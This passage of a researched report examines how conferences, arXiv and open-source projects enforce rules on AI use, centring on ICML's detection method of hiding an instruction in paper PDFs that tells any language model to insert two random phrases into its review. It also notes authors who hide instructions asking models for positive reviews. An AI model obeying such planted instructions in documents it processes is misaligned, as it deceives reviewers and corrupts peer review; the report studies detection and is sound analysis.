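The organisers then tested whether reviewers under the ban had kept to it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the method, which is based on work by Rao and colleagues. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked each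 match to make sure the reviewer wasn't just commenting on the hidden text.

The search found 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of what each had written. Every submission had to name one author as its "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other papers in return. ICML rejected 497 papers because the test had flagged their reciprocal reviewers, 398 people in all. The other 108 flagged reviewers weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

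### Why the phrases are stronger evidence

ICML's test differs from a detector mainly in its source of randomness. The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper, so a reviewer whose prose resembles a chatbot's is no more likely than anyone else to use them. A detector's error rate depends on how people write, which varies and changes over time.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an unaided reviewer happens to use ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that the two drawn for the paper are both among those ten is

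(10 × 9) / (170,000 × 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion

Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 8,000. ICML calculated it as 1 in 10,000 for all its reviews under the ban. This is the chance of any false flag in the whole conference, whereas a detector's 1 per cent applies to each text separately. With a chance this low, the base rate hardly matters. An accused reviewer can also see the phrases in the review and dispute the evidence.

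The test proves only that a language model processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The test result was enough to establish a violation under a total ban, but it would prove much less under Policy B, where a reviewer may give the paper to a model for help in understanding it.

ICML acknowledged that the method was easy to get round, that people knew about it for almost the whole review period, and that it might catch only the most careless reviewers, those who copied a model's answer straight into the form. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, although most did more than 80 per cent of the time in ICML's experiments.

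A survey after the conference suggests that the test missed some violations. Of the respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5 per cent told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model anyway. ICML caught 506 reviewers, between about 4 and 16 per cent of those under the ban, depending on how many of the reviewers who accepted either policy it had assigned to the ban. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and chairs answered the survey, and people who broke the rule may have been less willing to answer.

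Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on the reviews, and it classified only 52 per cent of those submitted under the ban as human-written. The rest may include reviews with small amounts of AI editing, some of it from grammar checkers that the ban allowed. Under Policy B, it classified 37 per cent as human-written, although 91.5 per cent of the reviewers reported using a language model. Much of that use, such as asking about an unfamiliar concept, probably left no trace in the text.

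### Consent, deception and co-authors

ICML's strongest defence is that reviewers had consented to the ban in advance, and those who preferred to use AI had another option. The 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited later were an exception, because they had to follow the ban if they took part. Authors had less say, since the organisers altered the PDFs of their papers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found a hidden instruction in the copy of her paper that the NeurIPS 2026 organisers had made for reviewers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

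NeurIPS adopted ICML's method of hiding instructions in submissions to enforce a rule against uploading papers to chatbots. The computer scientist Sören Auer objected that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" on which reviewing depends. But a hidden instruction doesn't tempt anybody to break the rule, and it has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper unaided. Nihar Shah reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from chatbots, but he ran the test at ICML and helped to develop the method, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it.

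Deception caused practical harm. Auer noticed hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions asking for a positive review, which ICLR treats as collusion. Auer withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who didn't ask may have done so.

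ICML's tiny error rate doesn't necessarily apply to NeurIPS. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, anyone who habitually used them would risk repeated false flags. Drawing the phrases at random solves this problem. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because doing so could make the test less effective.

The penalty for co-authors is harder to defend. Reviews are confidential, so co-authors could not have checked how their reciprocal reviewer was working, and a student could lose a paper because a senior colleague had pasted in a chatbot's answer. ICML did warn beforehand that a reviewer who failed in their duties could have all their papers rejected, and each group of authors had chosen its reviewer. Punishing only the reviewer would spare the co-authors, but removal from the pool is a weak deterrent for people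 who review because the conference requires it.

The penalty was also uneven. ICML rejected the papers of 398 reviewers, but another 108 who had done the same thing had no linked submission to reject. In the survey, 36.5 per cent of reviewers under Policy B admitted to at least one use that the policy forbade. ICML could not use the hidden phrases to distinguish those uses from permitted ones, so it punished only reviewers who had accepted the stricter rule.

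## Enforcing rules without proving that AI was used

ICML could reject papers over AI-written reviews because its organisers had planted a means of detecting them. Most journals, preprint servers and open-source projects can't prove AI use this way. Many instead punish obvious carelessness, judge only the finished work, or limit or refuse submissions, none of which requires proof that AI was used.

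### When it pays to declare AI use

A simple model makes these measures easier to compare. Suppose a contributor has used AI under a rule that requires disclosure, and cares only about getting the work accepted. Let *d* be the disclosure penalty, here the drop in the chance of acceptance if the contributor declares. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches a contributor who stays silent, and *S* the sanction, measured in the same units. The contributor declares only if

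*d* < *pS*

Suppose that declaring AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, a figure invented for this example, and that the sanction for not declaring is the loss of a paper the journal would otherwise certainly accept, a drop of 100 points. The contributor then declares only if *p*, the chance of being sanctioned for not declaring, is above 5 per cent.

Few papers are sure of acceptance, so the real threshold is usually higher. ICLR accepted 27.4 per cent of its submissions for 2026. Rejection therefore lowers the average paper's chance of acceptance there by 27.4 points, and if declaring still lowers it by 5 points, *p* must exceed about 18 per cent. If a ban also stops the author from submitting four similar papers over the next year, *S* rises to 137 points and *p* only has to exceed about 4 per cent.

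The contributor also has to decide whether to submit at all. Submitting is worthwhile if *aR* > *c*, where *a* is the chance of acceptance, *R* the reward and *c* the effort needed to produce the work. AI tools have reduced *c* so much that a submission can be worth sending even if it is very unlikely to be accepted.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Punish visible carelessness | Attaches *p* and *S* to unchecked output instead of undeclared AI use |
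| Judge the work and hold the submitter responsible | Lowers *d*, if reviewers really ignore how the contributor made the work |
| Limit who may submit and how much | Raises *S*, because access becomes worth keeping, and raises *c* |
| Remove the reward or refuse the work | Lowers *R* or *a* |

The model doesn't account for conscience. ICLR's organisers enforced their 2026 AI rules largely by flagging reviews and looking for references to works that don't exist, so an author who used AI to polish the text ran almost no risk by not disclosing it. Yet 64 per cent of submissions included a disclosure statement. Some authors may have overestimated the risk, but many presumably complied because they thought they should.

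It also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which Laurent Pinchart relied on when he defended disclosure in the Linux kernel. For a regular contributor, losing a maintainer's trust makes *S* much larger than one rejection would, and the chance of discovery grows with each patch. If a maintainer has a 2 per cent chance of noticing hidden AI use in any one patch, somebody who hides it in 30 patches has a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of being noticed at least once.

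A further omission is the contributor who did not use AI but is suspected of it anyway. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promise "no penalty for using AI tools" but will reject pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage" (quoted by Hora and colleagues). The rule tries to bring *d* close to zero, and it makes *p* large because maintainers need no proof. But if declaring AI use really carries no penalty and silence is risky, the safest choice for someone who wrote a patch unaided is to falsely declare AI help.

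### Punishing visible carelessness

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". His examples, reported by the publishing news site Research Information, were references to works that don't exist and remarks that a chatbot had left in the text, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers from their experiments. Dietterich reasoned that readers can't trust anything in such a paper. After the ban, an author's new papers must pass peer review at a reputable journal or conference before they can go on arXiv.

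arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it, but bans them for failing to check their papers. An author who fully disclosed AI use would still face the ban for a fabricated reference, so the ban gives authors no extra reason to disclose. It does give them a reason to read their papers before posting them.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder procedure to CERN Courier (2026) in July. A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. After the suspension an author can ask for reinstatement. Whether arXiv then insists on peer-reviewed work depends on the reason for the suspension, and it typically lifts the condition after three such papers. Authors can also appeal, as the research-integrity specialist Anna Abalkina pointed out when she welcomed the ban.

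Co-authors who agreed to be on the paper share the liability. This is easier to defend than ICML's practice of rejecting papers over one author's conduct as a reviewer, because any co-author can check a reference list before submission. arXiv makes two exceptions. It treats adding people without their knowledge as serious misconduct by whoever did it, and generally refers the case to that person's institution. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, though it may still suspend the member who posted the paper without clearance.

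The main objection is that arXiv can't apply the ban at the necessary scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cited an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal. If they pursued only a few, he argued, the risk would be too low to change behaviour.

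How low the enforcement rate can be depends on how much trouble it is to comply. The inequality for disclosure works here too, with the time needed to check references in place of *d*. Suppose an author needs an hour to check the references and values a year's access to arXiv at 100 hours of work. Checking is worthwhile if skipping it carries more than a 1 per cent chance of a ban. If one unchecked list in five contains a fabricated reference, arXiv would have to act against more than 5 per cent of the offending papers, or a little over 200 out of 4,000 a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but partial enforcement could work on authors who know about the ban and take it seriously. Richardson's worry applies more to everything else the policy covers, such as plagiarism and misleading content, which take far longer to establish than a missing reference.

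ICLR's check for its 2026 meeting shows that even establishing fairly that a cited work doesn't exist takes several rounds of human review. A program extracted the references from every submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. It made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before the chairs desk rejected it, and its authors could appeal.

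ICLR didn't publish the number of papers it rejected for fabricated references. It can be no more than 779, the number of submissions ICLR desk rejected for all procedural and content violations, or 4 per cent. Checking the references was feasible because the program had narrowed the search and because a cited work either exists or doesn't. An author whom the program wrongly flagged could settle the matter by producing the cited work.

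Fabricated references may become scarce as evidence. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He found that these tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining errors are small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. ICLR's program would pass a real paper cited for the wrong claim, although this can mislead a reader more than a fabricated reference. A late November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Sigurðsson expects the same problem with any quality check, because AI tools change and authors react to what arXiv does.

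Honest newcomers are more exposed to these penalties than established researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that fabricated ones were especially common among small and early-career teams. A newcomer may not know that chatbots invent references, and a one-year ban takes up a large part of a doctorate. Having to get through peer review first is also harder for someone who has never published. Researchers who cite literature in other languages face more false alarms, and they depend on organisers being as careful as ICLR's were.

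### Judging the work and holding the submitter responsible

Some projects ignore whether AI was used and apply their ordinary standards, an approach Yang and colleagues call "quality-first". The maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks code for likely mistakes, say they "cannot and will not attempt to ban" AI-assisted work. They ask contributors to use AI only for changes they could understand, fix and defend themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who created the file-transfer tool curl, has argued that a worthless report has the same effect whether a person or a model wrote it.

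Policies can also make the submitter responsible for a contribution. Hora and colleagues found such a clause in 122 of 281 policies, and no policy said that contributors were not accountable. The maintainers of the social network software Mastodon call the human contributor "the sole party responsible". Some maintainers have since tightened their policies to require evidence. One explained a revision with the words "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", and another began to require proof that AI-assisted changes work.

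If reviewers judge only the work, contributors have no reason to hide how they made it, and *d* falls to zero. But as the kernel debate showed, many reviewers treat a patch differently once they know the contributor used AI, so *d* seldom falls that far.

The larger difficulty is that judging the work takes up reviewers' scarce time, so many projects judge how it looks instead. The maintainers of the database rqlite may close, without comment, any pull request that seems to be "generated without any apparent thought by the actual programmer". This takes seconds, but it means they are guessing about the person who sent the code rather than judging the code itself.

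Newcomers are the most likely to be wrongly suspected of using AI, because maintainers have no earlier work to compare the patch with. A beginner can also submit a correct fix but be unable to defend it in discussion, particularly if a model helped to find it. Rules that require people to write their own messages make this harder for those with little English. Maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide comments that they believe AI wrote, without notice. Directus, a content-management system, allows contributors to use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages, which removes most of the language difficulty while keeping a person responsible for the code.

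### Limiting who may submit and how much

Caps ration the time of the people who check submissions, regardless of each submission's quality. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter at most two new papers a calendar month and three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators restrained the few people who went far beyond it. That limit is now uncertain, and arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

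Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. He said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) for the news site 404 Media that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. If he is right, a cap suits the problem well, because it restrains the heaviest submitters and affects almost no one else. It also discourages carelessness, because a rejected paper counts towards the limit and uses up half the author's allowance for the month.

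The early results are unclear. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4 per cent more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8 per cent a month over the previous two years. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. One month of data can't separate a small effect of the cap from ordinary seasonal variation. Total submissions are also a poor test of a policy whose main aim is to share moderators' time more fairly. Better measures would be the number of papers from the most prolific submitters and how long other authors wait.

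The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large collaboration can easily get round it by rotating the task, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed, but a lone researcher can't. Avasthi (2026) objected to the principle of a limit. In a blog post that she disclosed having drafted with Claude, she argued that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on the availability of volunteer moderators, not on how much science people are doing. She wrote that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Her objection is strongest for the few authors who produce three sound papers a month. For everybody else, the cap may speed up moderation.

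A different arXiv rule is much harder on newcomers. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but someone outside academia or at a small university with no active arXiv users has to persuade a stranger to endorse them.

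*On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, an article from the research institute Data & Society, describes arXiv's traditional filter as closer to "career review" than peer review. Experienced moderators could often judge a paper at a glance because they knew the authors, the subfield and its recurring arguments. AI can now imitate an insider's style, so a paper's surface reveals less. Endorsement shifts the test from the text to the author's connections.

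Open-source maintainers have introduced similar limits. The llama.cpp maintainers, whose program runs language models on ordinary computers, tightened their AI rules six times between November 2025 and March 2026, and in March they limited new contributors to one open pull request. The developers of Kilo Code, a coding tool, ask everyone to keep to three open pull requests. Maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, close pull requests from new contributors if a language model wrote most of the change with little human input, though they might review the same patch from a regular contributor.

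*How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* describes how Ghostty, a terminal program, moved from requiring disclosure to requiring vouching in six months. In August 2025 Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, required contributors to declare AI help so that maintainers could decide how closely to review their work. By January 2026 the number of bad pull requests had risen about tenfold, and he banned AI-assisted ones unless they addressed an issue the project had already accepted. From February, first-time contributors had to open a discussion, in their own words, asking a maintainer to vouch for them. The project automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Hashimoto uses AI heavily in his own programming, so he wasn't trying to keep AI out of the project.

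Vouching makes bans harder to evade. Without it, a person whom a project blocks can open a new account in minutes, so the block has little effect. If every new account needs a voucher, losing an account matters, and *S* becomes a deterrent. Ghostty also keeps a public denouncement list that blocks people who send obvious slop, and other projects may consult it. A block can therefore spread beyond the project that imposed it, and somebody whom Ghostty wrongly lists could lose access to projects that never saw the patch.

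For an honest newcomer, the main burdens of vouching are delay and the discomfort of asking. It may also save work, since a maintainer can say early on that the project doesn't want the change. Its fairness depends on whether maintainers answer strangers at all, and no study has counted how many vouch requests succeed.

### Removing the reward or refusing the work

curl had paid for reports of security flaws since 2019. By January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. In late 2024 about one report in six was valid, and during 2025 the share fell below one in twenty as AI-written reports arrived. One described a flaw in a function that curl had deleted a decade earlier, and another a flaw in a function that had never existed. The prize explains the volume. If a report made up by a chatbot had even one chance in a hundred of being right,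 it would be worth more than $11 on average, far above the cost of a prompt, while the project's experts spent hours refuting the other 99.

Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026, and curl's security policy now threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste the team's time. He reported in April that the flood of worthless reports had visibly subsided. But curl had also returned to the reporting platform HackerOne with a system based on reporters' reputations, so ending the payments may not be the only reason. In 2025 Joshua Rogers, working with the AI security tool ZeroPath, found more than 100 real bugs in curl that conventional tools had missed, so AI use was not in itself the problem.

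Ending the bounty takes away income from honest newcomers and, for some, a way into a security career. A reputation system favours people who already have a record. Projects also can't remove rewards that others offer. Maintainers of Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, saw the number of issues double and traced the increase to coordinated submissions from Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI.

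Some maintainers refuse code from outsiders, however it was written. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz of tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, announced that the project would automatically close outsiders' pull requests. He had been using Claude Code to turn rough notes into GitHub issues, and other people gave those issues to their own AI tools and sent him plausible patches that missed the point. Ruiz asked why he should want strangers to write code for him when writing it had become the easiest part. tldraw still accepts bug reports and discussion, where outsiders can supply knowledge that the maintainers lack. Beginners who hope to learn by getting a first patch merged have to go elsewhere.

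The Rust compiler team is more selective and lets reviewers decline burdensome pull requests. Reviewers can give this reason honestly because they know best how much work a patch would take them. But the burden depends partly on who sent the patch. A large change from a colleague who will fix its faults is less trouble than the same change from a stranger, so newcomers will probably receive more of these refusals.

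Jazzband, a collective that maintained 84 Python projects, announced in March 2026 that it would close. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, named the flood of AI-generated submissions on GitHub as the trigger. Jazzband's 3,135 members shared permission to change code, which had seemed safe when the worst likely accident was somebody merging the wrong patch. GitHub has begun to offer less drastic options, including settings that restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off.

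Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI work in the 281 policies they studied and sorted them into ten kinds. The last column of the table gives the likely burden on an honest newcomer, which they did not measure.

| Countermeasure | Count | Likely cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 (48.4%) | No explanation of what was wrong |
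| Ban or block users | 39 (20.8%) | Exclusion, with no good record to set against one bad patch |
| Forbid autonomous agents | 26 (13.8%) | Little, if a person submits the work |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 (4.8%) | Refusal or tighter limits, however good the work |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 (3.2%) | A wait, but less wasted effort |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 (2.1%) | Little |
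| Label pull requests | 4 (2.1%) | A wrong label to contest |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 (1.6%) | Slower progress |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 (1.6%) | No way to contribute code |
| Denounce users publicly | 3 (1.6%) | A public accusation that other projects may act on |

The percentages are shares of the 188 countermeasures, not of the policies. The 91 clauses on closing pull requests appear in about a third of the policies. The clauses describe what maintainers say they may do, and a project that threatens bans may never have imposed one. Still, the most popular responses are those that take maintainers the least work. Vouching and prior approval, which give newcomers a way to show good faith, are rarer because somebody has to answer the requests.

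Autonomous agents, which work without a person supervising each step, pose a separate problem because they have no reputation to lose and may never read the policy. The maintainers of llama.cpp directly tell agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if the agent reads the instruction and obeys it. The testing tool Vitest has a more practical rule. Maintainers label a submission "maybe automated" if it appears to have had no human involvement, and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. An honest newcomer who is mislabeled can correct the mistake with one reply if they see the label in time. The maintainers of Requests permanently ban accounts that send pull requests in bulk like a bot, even if the account belongs to a human.

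A few projects restrict AI to help newcomers. LLVM bars contributors from using it on "good first issues", the easy problems that maintainers set aside for beginners, because an agent could solve them all in an afternoon and leave people nothing to learn on. Breaches of this rule are no easier to prove than breaches of the others. But beginners who let a model do the exercise lose most of the benefit, so at least some have their own reason to comply.

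## Whether the rules improve the quality of contributions

Even a well-enforced rule could leave papers and code no better than before. Whether a disclosure rule or a ban improves what people submit is a separate question from whether AI-assisted work is better or worse than other work. AI-assisted patches might have more bugs, and a disclosure rule might do nothing to reduce them. Or the patches might be as good as any others, and the rule might still help because contributors check their work before signing a statement about it. Researchers have studied the quality of AI-assisted work far more than the effect of the rules.

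### Fabricated references in medical papers

One of the largest recent measurements of quality in papers counted fabricated references. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers from the free archive PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in The Lancet. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the cited title. It then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

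The audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

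These figures are probably too low. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23 per cent of them, according to HealthDay. An invented paper has no identifier, so fabricated references are likely to be more common among those left out. A smaller error raises the figures. The program's precision was 91 per cent, so about 9 per cent of the references it flagged were probably not fabricated.

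The rise was steepest from mid-2024, when the first papers written with chatbots would have got through review and production, which suggests that AI caused much of it. Topaz's team also mentions paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive includes.

Even if AI caused every fabricated reference, we would learn little from the audit about the typical AI-assisted paper. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that at least 89 per cent of biomedical papers in December 2025 had AI help. If one paper in 277 has a detectable fabricated reference, and all of those papers had AI help, then roughly one AI-assisted paper in 250 has one. Fabricated references measure how often authors fail to check their work, a narrower question than whether AI makes papers worse.

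Reviewers' scores cover more of a paper's quality but are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave papers with AI-assisted text an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. This gap doesn't show that AI lowered the quality, because less experienced authors may use AI more and also write weaker papers.

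In the same data, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues allowed for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. This gap arose because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and weak papers were more likely to contain AI-assisted text.

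### Pull requests by agents and by people

Researchers can follow a code change after its acceptance to see whether it needed repair. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a mistake in an earlier one, and had people and a language model verify the matches. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often agents' and people's changes introduced bugs. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied files that specify which servers, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. They paired each agent's pull request with a human one from the same project and period, and checked both for settings that tend to waste resources or cause trouble later, such as oversized servers.

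| Study | What it compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests, merged by June 2025 | Needed a verified fix within 30 days | Agents 3.7%, humans 2.3% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 of each, merged into Python projects by November 2025 | Introduced a bug | Agents comparable or lower, mostly without a significant difference |
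| Barrak and colleagues | 2,645 pairs, January 2025 to May 2026 | Introduced a questionable setting | Agents 10.4%, humans 10.3% |

Agents did worse than people in the first comparison and about as well in the other two. Takerngsaksiri et al. and Mazloomzadeh et al. both used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, but chose different projects, periods and definitions of a defect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the same problem in other studies of AIDev, which report opposite results on acceptance, the size of changes and the effort of reviewing them.

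The higher repair rate may also reflect missing review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. Unreviewed patches written by people might need repairs just as often. Comparing agents and people within the same projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, but the margin of error ran from 1.10 to 2.39. The agents in that study were also much older than those contributors use now.

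Acceptance rates are a poor substitute for defect rates because they also depend on how readily a project accepts contributions. In Barrak and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 87.4 per cent of the pull requests that people had opened without mentioning an agent but whose commits contained traces of one, and 78.9 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The agent-assisted work had the higher overall rate because people used agents most in projects that accept nearly everything. Within the same project, maintainers merged it 4 percentage points less often than the rest.

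Rejection does not necessarily mean that the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent. Many closed pull requests duplicated other work or had no stated reason for closure. Of the merged ones, 15.4 per cent had needed a reviewer's explicit involvement, so part of their quality came from the reviewer.

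*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured review time at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

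The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so defects did not visibly increase. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers overlooked more, and He and colleagues warn that counts of undone changes miss slower damage to the code. Open-source projects may show the opposite pattern in review time. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers accepted AI users' work faster than other work, mostly without explicit review.

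### What happened where rules existed

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a disclosure rule or a ban on the quality of papers or code. The most direct comparison is Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich's 2026 study of GitHub projects. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), it links adopting an AI policy with more disclosure and more extensive discussion in review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) adds that code quality also differed, but does not give the direction. Longer discussion could mean closer checking, or more work for the same result. Projects that write a policy may already have had more attentive maintainers.

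The evidence from journals is cruder. Disclosure policies spread to most leading journals between 2023 and 2025, while the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose about sixfold. The policies did not prevent the rise, though it might have been steeper without them. A better test would compare fabricated references in journals with and without a policy, as He and Bu did for AI writing.

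In software, a disclosure rule is unlikely to catch the worst contributions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or similar, and found 1,786 in 76 repositories after removing false matches. Contributors had declared AI use in only 14 per cent, sometimes only after a maintainer asked. That share may be a little low, because maintainers may be less inclined to call a patch slop if its author disclosed using AI, and it includes projects that did not require disclosure. Still, a maintainer who relied on declarations to find these patches would have missed most of them.

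Maintainers rarely merged the flagged patches and typically closed them within three days. Ordinary review was therefore already keeping most of these patches out of the projects, but it took maintainers' time. A rule that deterred such patches might save many hours without improving the accepted code, and a study of accepted code alone would not measure that benefit.

Practitioners seem to expect more from automated checks than from disclosure rules. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked 229 practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Tighter automated testing was the most popular, chosen by 73 per cent, while 63 per cent chose compulsory disclosure. These answers are opinions, not evidence that either measure works. They do fit the pattern in the slop data, since a test can fail a patch whether or not the contributor was honest.

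### Why simple comparisons mislead

Maintainers usually write a rule because something has gone wrong, so comparing contributions before and after the rule can be misleading. Bad pull requests to Ghostty, for example, rose about tenfold after the project began to require disclosure, but the likely cause is the general spread of coding agents rather than the rule.

A rule can just as easily get credit for an improvement it didn't cause. Suppose a project usually gets 20 bad patches a month, gets 60 in an unusually bad month, and adopts a rule in response. If the number then falls to 30 by itself, the rule will seem to have halved the problem. Raskin and colleagues counted 62 flagged pull requests in January 2026, 342 in May and 335 in July. Projects that adopted a rule in May could have credited it with ending the growth, although the numbers levelled off across all the repositories.

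Afroz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from earlier trends in 294 projects. They fitted a model to activity in 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025. Pull requests were 6.8 per cent above the projection, and the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18 per cent below it. But they had no comparison group of projects without AI, so they could not separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025. Using the same method to test a rule would raise the same problem.

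Undeclared AI use causes a different error. Suppose that AI-assisted patches have a defect rate of *a* and human-written ones a rate of *h*, and that a share *u* of the undeclared patches were in fact AI-assisted. The undeclared group then has a defect rate of *ua* + (1 − *u*)*h*, and the gap between declared and undeclared patches is

*a* − [*ua* + (1 − *u*)*h*] = (1 − *u*)(*a* − *h*)

If the true rates are 6 and 4 per cent and 44 per cent of the undeclared patches used AI, the measured gap is 1.1 points instead of 2. At 89 per cent, it shrinks to 0.2 points, too small for most studies to detect. Both values of *u* come from the hypothetical cases for the Linux kernel in which half or nine-tenths of commits needed the AI tag. In those cases, tagged commits would have been a poor way to track bug rates. Barrak and colleagues' data have the same weakness, because the researchers had to count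 a patch as human if the agent had left no trace.

A rule can also change who declares AI use. If careful contributors start declaring it because a project now asks them to, the declared patches will seem to improve even though nobody is writing better code.

The AI models and the rules also change during a study. A project that adopted a rule in mid-2025 would have seen several new generations of coding agents within a year, and any improvement in its patches could be due to them. Maintainers often rewrite their rules too. Hora and colleagues found that policy files that had changed grew from an average of 59 lines to 71, so a study that records only the adoption date would mix the effects of different rules.

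### Random assignment at ICML and NeurIPS

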